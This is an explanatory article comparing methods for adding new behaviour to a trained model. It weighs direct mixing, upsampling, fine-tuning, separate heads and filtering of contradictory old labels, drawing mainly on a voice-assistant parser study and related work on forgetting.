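# Adding new behaviour to a trained model: direct mixing, upsampling, fine-tuning and multi-task training compared

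## What does it mean to add a behaviour and leave the rest unchanged?

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from training examples, each of which pairs an input with the output its developers want. After training, the developers often want different outputs for some inputs, such as support for a new command or a better answer to a sensitive question. They collect a small set of new examples, from a few dozen to a few thousand, and must combine it with the existing model and often a much larger set of old data, both of which reflect what they wanted before. The several ways to do this differ in how well the model learns the new behaviour and how much the rest of its behaviour changes.

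Gaddy, Kouzemtchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Conflicting Data when Updating a Neural Semantic Parser*, studied such updates for the part of a voice assistant that turns a request into a structured command. The model labels each query with what the user wants. In one update, the label for "Where is there construction on the highway?" should change from road conditions to traffic, while the label for "Are roads icy?" should stay road conditions.

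The construction query is a *changed input* because its correct output differs after the update. The ice query is a *nearby unchanged input*, which resembles the changed inputs but keeps its output. A request for directions is a *clearly unaffected input*. Only queries with the old road-condition label can change in this update, so a simple rule over the old labels is enough to exclude it. No such rule can separate the construction query from the ice query, because both had that label.

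This matters because the old data also contain construction queries. Each is a *contradictory old example*, an old training example that still carries the output the update should replace. Gaddy and colleagues simulated the update by working backwards from a public collection of queries that already used the traffic label. They kept 50 traffic queries as new examples, set 100 aside for testing and gave the rest the road-condition label. This produced almost 9,900 contradictory old examples, more than a quarter of the old data. They also added 50 nearby unchanged inputs to the new set to mark where the change stops. The same problem can occur in real assistants when developers add a podcast command, because the old data may already contain podcast requests under a general media label.

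### Ways of training on the new examples

*Direct mixing* combines the old data and the new examples into one training set and trains the model on all of it. It needs the old data and a full training run, but no extra parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model, also called weights).

*Upsampling* is direct mixing with the new examples repeated or sampled more often during training. In the traffic update, each of the 50 new examples would have to appear about 200 times to match the number of old examples that contradict them. Upsampling otherwise has the same requirements as direct mixing.

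*Fine-tuning* continues training from the finished model's weights, mainly on the new examples. In its simplest form, it needs neither the old data nor a full retraining. This is a large part of its appeal for language models, because their initial training on huge amounts of text (pretraining) has become too expensive to repeat for each change (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026, *Forgetting in Language Models*).

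*Replay* means including old data, or a substitute for it, while fine-tuning. The substitute can come from the model itself, since a language model can generate text that resembles its training data. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes an update of the open model Nemotron 3 Super that used both a portion of the model's original training data and fresh outputs from the unmodified model. Unlike direct mixing, replay starts from a finished model, and developers can choose which old data to bring back. Gaddy and colleagues, for example, kept all the clearly unaffected old data in their fine-tuning stage, so it already included a good deal of replay.

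*Multi-task training with separate heads* trains on old and new data together but gives each its own output layer, or head, on top of shared inner layers. Gaddy and colleagues trained the old head only on old data, and the new head on the new examples plus the clearly unaffected old data. Developers can discard the old head after training. The method needs the old data, a full training run and a second output layer during training.

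Researchers use "multi-task" for two different things. In the older sense, it means shared layers with several heads, a design that *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) traces to 1993. In recent work on language models, it usually means *joint training*, where one model with one output layer is trained on the data of all tasks at once. *The Order Matters* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, pools and shuffles its datasets, trains one shared set of added weights on the result and calls this multi-task fine-tuning. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses "multi-task learning" more loosely, for both joint training and training on one task after another, neither of which uses separate heads.

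When used to update a model, joint training on old and new data is the same as direct mixing. Good results for "multi-task training" in a 2026 paper are therefore little evidence about separate heads. They may not be much evidence about updates either, because Zhu and colleagues combine mathematics, science, coding and logic, and learning to solve logic puzzles does not change the right answer to an algebra problem.

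### Contradiction and forgetting

An update can fail because of the data or because of the weights, and the remedies are different.

Contradictory labels are a fault in the data, so changing the starting weights or training speed can't fix them. If a training set gives 9,900 traffic queries one label and 50 another, no model can fit both. The inputs whose behaviour was meant to change tend to keep their old outputs. Direct mixing failed this way in the comparison by Gaddy and colleagues.

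Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour through later training. It happens because the same weights help compute the output for every input. A training step that improves the answer to the construction query also shifts the answers to other queries a little, and bare fine-tuning does nothing to correct those shifts. Marek and colleagues showed this clearly by training a small language model on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1000. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. Forgetting accounted for the whole loss, because every problem began with the name of its task and so no example contradicted any other.

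Direct mixing trains the model on old and new data together from beginning to end, so there is no later stage in which the old behaviour could fade. However, the model also trains on every old example that contradicts the new behaviour.

Addressing one cause can make the other worse. Replay protects old behaviour, but it also brings back the contradictory old examples unless someone filters them out. Replay data generated by the model has the same problem, because the unmodified model will label a construction query the old way. Leaving out the old data removes the contradiction but exposes all other behaviour to forgetting. Gaddy and colleagues note that most earlier research on updating neural networks avoided this trade-off by assuming that none of the old data conflicted with the new labels. Success in that research shows that a method limits forgetting, but an update like the traffic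 one also requires handling contradictory old examples.

### Limiting side effects, and counting them

Several techniques try to keep fine-tuning from changing too much. One of them, the *KL penalty*, works on the model's outputs. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one such set of probabilities, $P$, lies from another, $Q$:

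$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i p_i\,(\log p_i - \log q_i)$$

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to token $i$. The result is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the old model gave two candidate words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the updated model gives each 0.5. With the old model as $P$ and natural logarithms, the divergence is $0.9\,(\log 0.9 - \log 0.5) + 0.1\,(\log 0.1 - \log 0.5)$, or about 0.37. The order of the models matters, since swapping them gives about 0.51.

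A KL penalty adds this quantity to the loss, the number that training tries to make small. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) gives the usual form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x) \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary loss on the new examples, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before the update, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over inputs. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and setting it to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues put the old model first in the penalty and compute it on replay data. Their version is steepest where the update almost rules out something the old model often produced. With the updated model first, the penalty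 is steepest where the update makes common something the old model almost never produced. Developers may want that kind of change on inputs where the behaviour is meant to change, so the choice of which inputs the penalty covers matters a good deal.

*LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) restricts the weights instead. It freezes each chosen weight matrix and trains only the product of two much thinner matrices, which it adds to the frozen one. The thickness of these matrices is the rank, $r$, and *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) gives the usual scaling of the product as $\alpha/r$, where $\alpha$ is a constant that the developer sets. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16.8 million numbers, while the two thin matrices at rank 8 hold about 65,000. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method and used it to cut the number of trainable parameters in GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000. The model's behaviour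 can still change on any input, including those where it was meant to stay the same, because the added product takes part in every computation.

*Merging* happens after training. Developers add or average the weights of separately trained versions of a model. For example, in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) choose a point between the old model's weights and the retrained model's.

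They aimed to reduce *negative flips*, which are inputs that the old model got right and the updated model gets wrong, such as a common voice command that stops working. Average accuracy can hide these because gains elsewhere cancel them out. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give an example from two generations of the Qwen language model. Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 answered with the howler monkey.

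Published rates of negative flips are not always comparable. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of flips by all tested inputs, whereas Sheng and Lu divide by the inputs that the old model got right. If an old model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and its successor gets 40 of those 800 wrong, the rate is 4% by the first definition and 5% by the second. When an update deliberately changes which outputs are correct, it makes sense to score both models against the new correct outputs. The old model is then wrong on every input whose correct output changed, so negative flips can occur only on the other inputs.

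A language model's knowledge has no old labels to identify the inputs that are clearly unaffected. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) uses distance instead. After teaching a model a new fact, the study tests it on facts one to five links away, with up to 30 at each distance, and counts only those that were already in the model's knowledge. It also includes 50 unrelated questions to distinguish local damage from a general decline.

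### An early example from language models

In 2021, OpenAI tried to change how its language model GPT-3 answered sensitive questions by fine-tuning it on 80 questions with answers of 40 to 340 words (*Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset*, 2021). The set was about 120 kilobytes, compared with 570 gigabytes of original training data. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, report that seventy questions covered broad topics such as history and technology, and ten covered subjects on which the model had done badly. One of the ten was "What makes a person beautiful?", with an answer explaining that standards of beauty differ between people and cultures. They fine-tuned models of eight sizes on this set for two passes, without replay.

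Human raters found that the fine-tuned models came closer to the intended positions than the originals did, and the gain was greatest for the largest model. The fine-tuned models also came closer than control models fine-tuned on neutral text from books and Wikipedia, so good prose alone does not explain the gain. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart among the 80 samples, so the change had spread well beyond its examples. That was welcome here, but narrow training can also spread unwanted behaviour. In preliminary runs, about 60 samples were enough for the largest model, but that figure was based mostly on measures of form, such as punctuation and answer length.

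The evidence that everything else stayed the same is weaker. On 18 tests of arithmetic, language and general knowledge, the largest fine-tuned model scored within three percentage points of the original, and within one point on 12 of them. It scored lower on 12 tests and higher on six, a split that could easily be due to chance. However, these tests cover clearly unaffected inputs, and every question in the behavioural test set targeted a known weakness. The published scores therefore don't show what happened on nearby unchanged inputs, such as ordinary questions about health or relationships that GPT-3 had already answered well.

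Developers now make such changes with far more material. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the material used at Anthropic, which includes model-written documents about the intended character, carefully revised example conversations, and varied reinforcement-learning environments, which score the model's own attempts.

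## What happened when the methods were compared on the same updates?

Gaddy and colleagues tested direct mixing, upsampling, fine-tuning and separate heads on the same five simulated updates, along with two ways of filtering the old data. They scored changed, nearby unchanged and clearly unaffected inputs separately, so the results show both how well each method taught the change and what else it altered. No other published study appears to have compared all four methods this way, which makes the experiment worth examining closely but is also a reason for caution.

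### Five simulated updates

The queries come from TOP, a public dataset that Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Semantic Parsing for Task Oriented Dialog using Hierarchical Representations*. They asked crowd workers what they would ask an assistant that could help with navigation and events, and collected 44,783 queries. Two annotators labelled each query, and a third settled any disagreements.

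A label in TOP is a tree. The command is at the root, and its arguments are below it, each tied to the words that supply it. An argument can contain another command. In "Driving directions to the Eagles game", for example, the destination is a request to look up an event. The dataset has 25 commands and 36 kinds of argument, and about 9% of the requests are labelled "unsupported" because the labelling scheme did not cover them.

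For every update, Gaddy and colleagues worked backwards from these published labels, as when they merged the traffic command into the road-condition one. A short script can do this because merging only removes a distinction. The parser then had to recover that distinction, and the researchers already had the correct labels.

The other four updates follow the same plan. One adds a command for estimating arrival times. Previously, a question about whether someone leaving now would reach New York City by one o'clock was labelled unsupported, with no arguments. "What major city has the worst traffic?" was also unsupported and remains so. Another update adds an argument to an existing command. "Which route to work has less traffic?" used to be labelled as a plain request for directions to work, and its new label also marks "traffic" as an obstruction. A third splits a new command off from a related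 one and also changes the arguments. The last groups queries that previously had several different labels under one new command.

All five updates used the same split as the traffic one, with 100 test queries from each of the three groups, 50 changed and 50 nearby unchanged new examples, and the remaining 35,341 queries as old data. The number of contradictory old examples ranged from 135 in the update with several old labels to 9,894 in the traffic update. The rule for finding clearly unaffected queries used a list of affected commands that the researchers wrote by hand. They suggest that a team could also produce the list by running the old model on the new examples and noting which commands it predicts.

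The parser had about 100 million parameters, nearly all of them in BERT, a pretrained language model that read the query. A small decoder then wrote out the tree, at each step opening a labelled bracket, closing one, or copying a word from the query. Gaddy and colleagues scored the parser by exact match, which counts an output as correct only if the whole tree is right. Gupta and colleagues' best parser got 78.5% of the trees right on their own test set, so a score in the seventies is normal for this dataset.

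### What each method learned and lost

The researchers ran each method five times on each update. The table shows average accuracy over the five updates, in percent. The last column is the plain mean of the other three.

| Method | Changed | Nearby unchanged | Clearly unaffected | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data only | 0.0 | 71.7 | 76.0 | 49.2 |
| New examples only | 53.8 | 24.0 | 77.6 | 51.8 |
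| Direct mixing | 3.1 | 71.2 | 75.4 | 49.9 |
| Upsampling | 3.4 | 71.8 | 76.4 | 50.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 62.1 | 39.6 | 78.0 | 59.9 |
| Separate heads | 65.5 | 65.5 | 78.0 | 69.7 |
| Filtering with deletion | 51.4 | 69.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 |
| Filtering with partial labels | 68.3 | 68.2 | 78.0 | 71.5 |
| Full relabelling | 78.4 | 70.0 | 75.6 | 74.7 |

The "New examples only" row has a slightly misleading name, because its training set also included all the clearly unaffected old data. Both kinds of filtering use a classifier to find old examples that probably contradict the update. One kind deletes these examples, and the other keeps them but trains only on their new command, not the arguments. Full relabelling gives every old example its correct new label. It serves as an upper bound, since for many updates it would require thousands of new annotations, while the other methods need a hundred.

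Direct mixing barely changed the parser. It scored 3.1% on changed inputs, compared with zero for a parser that never saw the new examples, and its other two scores stayed within a point of the old ones. Upsampling did no better. A team that checked only whether existing behaviour had survived would have missed that both updates had failed.

In the arrival-time update, direct mixing seems to have done poorly because of old queries that resembled the 50 changed examples, not because those examples were rare. They made up about one in 700 training examples under direct mixing, and the parser got 0.8% of changed inputs right. In the row for new examples only, the contradictory and nearby unchanged old queries were removed, but more than 32,000 clearly unaffected queries remained. The 50 examples were therefore still only about one in 650, yet the parser got 53.6% of changed inputs right. This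 comparison assumes that training drew evenly from each set.

Fine-tuning learned the change far better, with 62.1% accuracy on changed inputs, but its accuracy on nearby unchanged inputs fell from 71.7% to 39.6%. Accuracy did not fall on inputs clearly unaffected by the change. Their old data had stayed in the training set for the second stage, whereas the nearby inputs had only 50 examples. Exact match does not show whether the parser applied the new command to too many of the nearby inputs or chose the right command but got an argument wrong.

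Fine-tuning used the same data as training on only the new examples, but started from the old model's weights. This added about 8 points on changed inputs and 16 on nearby unchanged ones. So the old weights carried over some useful knowledge, even about the group hurt most, though much less than the old data would have supplied.

Separate heads did slightly better than fine-tuning on changed inputs and much better on nearby unchanged ones, where they scored about 6 points below the old parser. That drop may overstate the harm done by using separate heads, since full relabelling also lost almost 2 points on these inputs, because a parser with an extra command to choose from can make a new kind of error. Separate heads scored 4.5 points below full relabelling on nearby unchanged inputs and about 13 points below it on changed ones, so much of the remaining room for improvement was in learning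 the new behaviour.

Filtering with partial labels had the best mean of any method that didn't need full relabelling. Filtering with deletion did less harm to performance on nearby unchanged inputs, but it learned the change less well than fine-tuning did.

### The 86% figure

Gaddy and colleagues summarise their results by saying that their best method closed 86% of the gap between a baseline and the upper bound. The method is filtering with partial labels, so the figure describes neither fine-tuning nor separate heads. It comes from the means in the last column:

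$$\frac{71.5 - 51.8}{74.7 - 51.8} \approx 0.86$$

The baseline score of 51.8 comes from using only the new examples, the best of the simple approaches, although the abstract gives the impression that the baseline is direct mixing. Starting from direct mixing, at 49.9, would put the share of the gap closed at 87%, so the choice of baseline hardly matters. By the same measure, separate heads closed 78% of the gap and fine-tuning closed 35%.

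A bigger problem is that the mean gives the three groups equal weight, though they differ greatly in size. In the update that adds an argument, changed queries make up 1.8% of the data and nearby unchanged ones 59%. Weighting each group by its share gives direct mixing an overall accuracy of about 76%, separate heads 77% and fine-tuning 55%. A developer who saw only these figures would conclude that fine-tuning had badly damaged the parser and that direct mixing was fine.

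In the traffic update, changed queries make up 28% of the data and nearby unchanged ones barely 1%. The same calculation for this update gives 51% for direct mixing, 72% for fine-tuning and 76% for separate heads. How much a method's side effects matter depends heavily on how often users send the affected inputs, and an ordinary test set can make a failed update look successful.

### Where the five updates disagree

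The averages also hide some large differences between the updates. Each pair below gives the accuracy on changed inputs, then on nearby unchanged inputs.

| Update | Contradictory old examples | Direct mixing | Fine-tuning | Separate heads | Filtering with partial labels | Full relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several old labels to one new command | 135 | 13.0 / 69.8 | 71.8 / 33.4 | 65.4 / 63.0 | 66.0 / 68.2 | 69.8 / 70.6 |
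| New argument | 485 | 1.8 / 81.0 | 45.4 / 42.4 | 39.0 / 79.2 | 59.2 / 80.8 | 73.4 / 81.4 |
| New command from unsupported queries | 1,569 | 0.8 / 70.0 | 58.2 / 35.0 | 66.8 / 61.6 | 68.2 / 69.8 | 80.2 / 72.2 |
| New command and new argument labels | 3,475 | 0.0 / 69.3 | 66.2 / 35.2 | 70.6 / 62.2 | 64.6 / 65.2 | 81.8 / 67.0 |
| Traffic split from road conditions | 9,894 | 0.0 / 66.2 | 69.0 / 52.2 | 85.6 / 61.6 | 83.4 / 56.8 | 86.8 / 59.0 |

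With direct mixing, the parser got more than 2% of changed inputs right in only one update, the one with the fewest contradictory old examples. In that update, fewer than three old examples contradicted each new one, but the parser still gave the old output most of the time.

On changed inputs, fine-tuning beat separate heads by 6.4 points in each of the two updates with the fewest contradictory old examples. Separate heads won the other three, and their largest lead, almost 17 points, came in the traffic update. One possible reason is that contradictory old examples can still be useful for training. The arguments of a traffic query stay the same after the update, so the almost 9,900 old examples can train the shared layers to find the location in such a query, even though their command labels are out of date. Updates with only a few hundred such examples provide less of this training. These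 five updates can't settle the question, since they also differ in the kind of change they make.

The results were much more consistent on nearby unchanged inputs. Separate heads beat fine-tuning in all five updates, by 9 points in the traffic update and by 27 to 37 points in the others. Fine-tuning did less damage in the traffic update than in any other. That update has only 422 nearby unchanged queries, and the new set includes 50 of them, more than a tenth, so it represents the group fairly well. In the update that adds an argument, 50 examples had to represent more than 21,000 queries.

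The traffic update is also where full relabelling did the most harm to nearby unchanged inputs, lowering their score from 64.6% with the old data to 59.0%. Once the labels are correct, traffic queries outnumber road-condition queries by more than twenty to one, so a parser trained on them will tend to label ambiguous queries as traffic. Some loss on inputs similar to the changed ones may be unavoidable even with perfect data.

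Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. Because the new set was so small, scores varied by several percentage points from run to run before averaging. The test sets are also small: an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of almost 5 points on 100 queries, and still about 2 points on the 500 queries behind each average. On changed inputs, separate heads lead fine-tuning by an average of 3.4 points, which could easily be chance. Their 26-point lead on nearby unchanged inputs is too large to be explained by chance.

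### Limits of the experiment

The updates were simulated, and in some ways they were easier than real ones. Gaddy and colleagues drew the new examples at random from the same pool as the test queries, so the examples were representative of the queries the parser was tested on. Developers who write their own examples are likely to produce a narrower set. Half of the new examples also showed where the new behaviour should not apply. If a team collected only examples of the new behaviour, fine-tuning would probably spread it further.

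The training settings may have hurt fine-tuning more than the other methods. The researchers took them from the defaults of an existing implementation and kept them fixed at 50,000 steps of 512 examples, with a learning rate of 0.0003. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. *When More Data Hurts* (Stengel-Eskin, Platanios and colleagues, 2022) used a rate thirty times lower, 0.00001, to train a BERT model to recognise voice commands. If the second stage of fine-tuning ran for the full 50,000 steps, the parser in the arrival-time update saw each new example about 800 times. A shorter or gentler second stage might have kept more of the old behaviour. The 32-point loss is therefore the number least likely to carry over to other settings. The failure of direct mixing should carry over better, because its cause lies in the data.

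The fixed settings also mean that the experiment compares accuracy and not cost. Nothing in these results shows how short fine-tuning could have been.

Gaddy and colleagues tested one update at a time and left sequences of updates to future work. They also used only one model, which was small even then, and one task, in which every output follows a fixed scheme.

### Evidence from other studies

No direct replication seems to exist, but several studies bear on parts of the result. In *Controllable Semantic Parsing via Retrieval Augmentation*, Pasupat, Zhang and Guu (2021) borrowed the method of creating old labels from new ones. They merged ten pairs of labels in MTOP, a similar dataset covering eleven domains, and tested parsers on the original labels. An ordinary parser trained on the merged labels fell from 83.3% to 69.6%. Their own parser looks up five similar labelled queries and reads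 them along with the request, so they could update it without retraining by swapping the labelled queries. It fell only from 84.5% to 81.2%. However, they gave it the correct new labels for the whole training set. Because the method avoids retraining but still needs that annotation, it should be compared with retraining on fully relabelled data, and it does not help a team that has only a hundred new examples.

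The same study shows how well mixing can work when nothing contradicts the new examples. Pasupat and colleagues trained an ordinary parser on ten domains plus 100 examples from an eleventh. It reached 70.7% accuracy on the new domain, compared with 87.6% when it had all of that domain's training data. Accuracy on the other domains was practically the same in both cases.

Lialin, Goel and colleagues (2020) provide an even closer contrast in *Update Frequently, Update Fast*, because they also used a BERT-based parser and took four of their six updates from TOP. They held back most of the examples of one class and then supplied them as an update, so the old data had too few examples of the class but no wrong ones. With 171 new queries about a school's location, direct mixing (retraining on old and new data together) raised the parser's score for that class from 0.15 to 0.65, on a scale from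 0 to 1. The same method scored 3.1% in the other experiment. The larger new sets here, of 171 to about 1,800 examples, account for some of the difference.

Fine-tuning on the new examples alone gave results similar to those of Gaddy and colleagues. It lowered exact match over all classes in all six updates, by 1 to 25 points. When Lialin and colleagues added old data to the fine-tuning, exact match came within a point of full retraining each time. This was safe because their old data contained nothing that the update was meant to replace.

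Old examples can also interfere with a new behaviour when their labels are still correct, simply because they resemble it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained on 30 examples of a new voice command mixed with a growing amount of old data, from 750 examples in total up to 18,000. Overall accuracy rose, but accuracy on the new command generally fell. They trace much of the fall to shared words. In a small dataset, "manager" may appear only in requests to find out who someone's manager is. A larger one also contains requests like "Add my manager's wife", so the word no longer reliably indicates the first kind of request. Making 32 copies of each new example helped with some commands and not with others. The effect was much milder than the near-total failure that Gaddy and colleagues saw.

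Some evidence from image recognition supports using separate heads. In *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a dataset's labels become more detailed. In one test, 50,000 old photographs had labels for 123 broad biological groups, and 50,000 new ones had labels for 810 species. Fine-tuning the old model on the new photographs gave 73.6% accuracy on species. Training on the old photographs as well, with a separate classifier for their labels on top of shared layers, raised this to 83.0%, close to the 84.5% reached when all the photographs had species labels. On the two other datasets, the same step closed about half of the gap between fine-tuning and giving every image detailed labels.

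These conditions were easier than those of a small update. The new set was as large as the old one, and the old labels were vague but still true, because naming an animal's species does not change its order. Lin and colleagues also did not score unchanged inputs separately. Their result therefore supports the idea that old labels can help train shared layers, but it gives no evidence that separate heads protect nearby behaviour.

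*ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, suggests that the trade-off in fine-tuning persists in much larger models. Its model, Qwen3-VL-8B, has about eighty times as many parameters as the TOP parser. The researchers updated an ad-screening system after new rules came into force, such as a ban on ads that exploit anxiety about appearance. The old data contradicted these rules because some ads that broke them were still labelled compliant. Fine-tuning on new examples alone raised the model's recall under the new rules (the share of offending ads it caught) from 0.443 to 0.748, but lowered its recall on the historical data from 0.858 to 0.432.

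When Ji and colleagues included about 40% of the old data in fine-tuning, historical recall recovered to 0.785, and recall under the new rules fell only to 0.733. Outdated labels did far less damage here than in the voice-assistant experiment, perhaps because they made up a smaller share of the old data. They still lowered recall, though. The full ARGUS system has language models argue over whether an old ad breaks the new rules, then replaces the outdated labels with the verdicts for further training. It reached a recall of 0.841 on the historical data and 0.836 under the new rules, both higher than fine-tuning with the old labels unchanged.

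## Why do contradictory old examples defeat mixing, and can they be removed?

Training raises the probability that a model gives to each label in its data. Suppose the same query occurs $n$ times with the new label and $m$ times with the old one, and the model gives the new label probability $p$ and the old label $1-p$. The usual loss sums the negative logarithms of these probabilities over all the examples:

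$$\mathcal{L}(p) = -n\log p - m\log(1-p)$$

This is smallest at $p = n/(n+m)$, so a model that fits its data well reproduces the proportions in it. The parser outputs the most probable label, so it never outputs the new label when $p$ is below one half. The traffic update has 50 new labels and 9,894 old ones, so $p$ is about 0.005. Longer training only brings the model closer to that value.

Real queries rarely repeat training examples word for word, but a network tends to compute similar outputs for similar inputs, so its answer to a query depends mainly on the labels of similar examples. It can still produce the new label for a query that closely resembles several new examples and few old ones, even when old labels outnumber new ones overall.

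Neural networks can cope with many randomly wrong labels, but *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that they can also cope with outdated ones. Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score was the correct solution's share of the probability, measured against every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. A model that copied the proportions in its data would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when a single false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem.

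An outdated label is a consistent error, because the old labelling scheme gave the same label to every such query. The distinction between consistent and random errors is not absolute, though. With one false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in each solution, the correct solution still got 55.6%, and three smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions even when the errors were random.

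*Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) looked for this kind of conflict inside language models. The researchers continued training GPT-2 XL on short biographies of invented people, 1,000 of whom had two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as where the person studied. A comparison model saw only one biography from each pair. At each layer, the researchers read off what the model would predict if it stopped there. Both models grew more certain up to layer 40 of 48. After that, the comparison model kept growing more certain, while the model trained on both biographies became less certain as a competing answer gained probability. This suggests that learning one answer had not erased the other.

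### Fewer contradictions or more new examples?

In the main comparison of methods, the number of contradictory old examples varied from update to update. Gaddy and colleagues also ran an experiment that fixed this number at 50. They mixed these 50 with the full set of unchanged queries, added between 25 and 200 new examples of the changed behaviour, and repeated every run without the contradictory examples. The table gives average accuracy on changed inputs over the five updates. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

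| New examples | Accuracy with 50 contradictory examples | Accuracy without them | New labels as a share of all labels on changed queries | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16.0% | 47.2% | 33% | 34% |
| 50 | 35.6% | 57.6% | 50% | 62% |
| 100 | 45.4% | 66.0% | 67% | 69% |
| 200 | 58.6% | 69.8% | 80% | 84% |

The parser kept a share of its accuracy close to the new labels' share of the data. This is roughly what would happen if each test query took its label from the most similar changed query in the training set. The parser therefore seems to follow the majority among similar examples, not the majority across all the data. If the overall majority had decided every query, 25 new examples would have achieved nothing and 100 would have achieved almost everything.

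Deleting 50 outdated labels helped about as much as collecting 150 more new examples. On average, the parser did about as well with 50 new examples and no contradictions as with 200 new examples and 50 contradictions. Results for individual updates were somewhat noisy. In one, accuracy fell from 72% to 65% when the number of new examples doubled with no contradictions present. With 200 new examples, contradictions did no measurable harm in the update that adds an argument, but they still lowered accuracy by 20 points in the update that groups several old labels under one command.

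The same arithmetic can be applied to direct mixing in the main comparison. The counts of contradictory examples below are calculated from the study's appendix by subtracting the 100 queries used for testing and the 50 new examples from the total number of changed queries in each update. The expected accuracy is the new labels' share multiplied by the accuracy that 50 new examples gave without contradictions.

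| Update | Contradictory old examples | New labels' share | Expected accuracy | Accuracy of direct mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several old labels to one new command | 135 | 27% | 14.6% | 13.0% |
| New argument | 485 | 9.3% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| New command from unsupported queries | 1,569 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| New command and new argument labels | 3,475 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Traffic split from road conditions | 9,894 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

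Direct mixing came close to the expected figure where old labels were least dominant and fell short elsewhere. This makes sense if several neighbours influence each prediction. When ten old examples surround each new one, even a query that closely matches a new example has mostly old labels nearby.

### Finding the outdated labels

Old inputs alone cannot show which labels are out of date. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* that if two labelling rules apply to exactly the same stream of inputs, no statistical test on unlabelled inputs can do better than chance at telling which rule is in force. A filter for contradictory examples therefore needs outside information, such as a written description of the change or some examples with new labels.

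Gaddy and colleagues built their filter from the 100 new examples. It works in four steps:

1. The hand-written rule sets aside the clearly unaffected old data, which stay in the training set.
2. A classifier learns to tell the 50 changed examples from the 50 nearby unchanged ones. It starts from the old parser's language encoder, averages the encoder's output over the words of the query, and passes the result through a small network.
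3. The classifier sorts the remaining old queries into those that probably changed and those that probably did not. The second group keeps its old labels.
4. The developers either delete the first group or keep the part of each label that they know.

The second step requires knowing which new examples changed. Annotators can record this, or a team can run the old model on the new queries and see where its output differs from the new label.

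The known part of a label is usually the command. Each flagged query gets the new command if the update introduces one, and keeps its old command if the update affects only arguments. The parser outputs the command first, as a single token, so the developers can compute the loss on that token alone. The parser then has to learn the arguments from other examples. The method does not handle an update that introduces several new commands, because the classifier cannot determine which one a flagged query should get.

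For many of the updates, the classifier was more than 90% accurate on queries it had not seen, but that can still leave many errors. If it were exactly 90% accurate on each kind of query, it would miss 989 of the 9,894 contradictory examples in the traffic update, and these would still outnumber the 50 new ones by about twenty to one. At the same accuracy, in the update that adds an argument, it would miss only about 49 of 485 contradictory examples but wrongly flag almost 2,100 of the 20,964 nearby unchanged queries, so about five out of six flags would be false alarms.

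The results were better than expected from these numbers. With filtering, the parser got 55.2% of the changed traffic queries right, almost the same as the 56% it reached with 50 new examples and no contradictions. Either the classifier was much more accurate on this update, or the examples it missed were unusual and had little effect on the test results. The second explanation is plausible because a classifier tends to miss the queries that look least like its training examples. Filtering also matched perfect deletion in the arrival-time update, but fell 8 to 13 points short in the other three.

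Even perfect deletion can help only a little, because it removes wrong information about the changed inputs but adds no new information. The parser still has only 50 examples to learn the new behaviour from. Partial labels can help more because they turn flagged queries into training examples for the new command. On changed inputs, they improved on deletion by 28 points in the traffic update, where the arguments stayed the same. The gain was only 4 points in the update that also changed argument labels, perhaps because the command was a smaller part of what the parser had to learn.

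False alarms do more harm with partial labels than with deletion. Deleting an unchanged query by mistake loses a good example, but giving it the new command adds a wrong label. In all four updates that introduced a command, accuracy on nearby unchanged inputs was 1 to 4 points lower with partial labels than with deletion. In the update that only added an argument, it was almost 4 points higher with partial labels. A false alarm in that update doesn't add a wrong command, because the flagged query keeps its old command, which is correct either way. Each difference is small enough to be noise, but together they fit this explanation.

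### Relabelling with a language model

Full relabelling beat partial labels by 10 points on changed inputs, but it needed too many human annotations to be practical. A current language model could instead read the new guidelines and the 100 new examples, then write a complete new label for each old query whose correct label might have changed.

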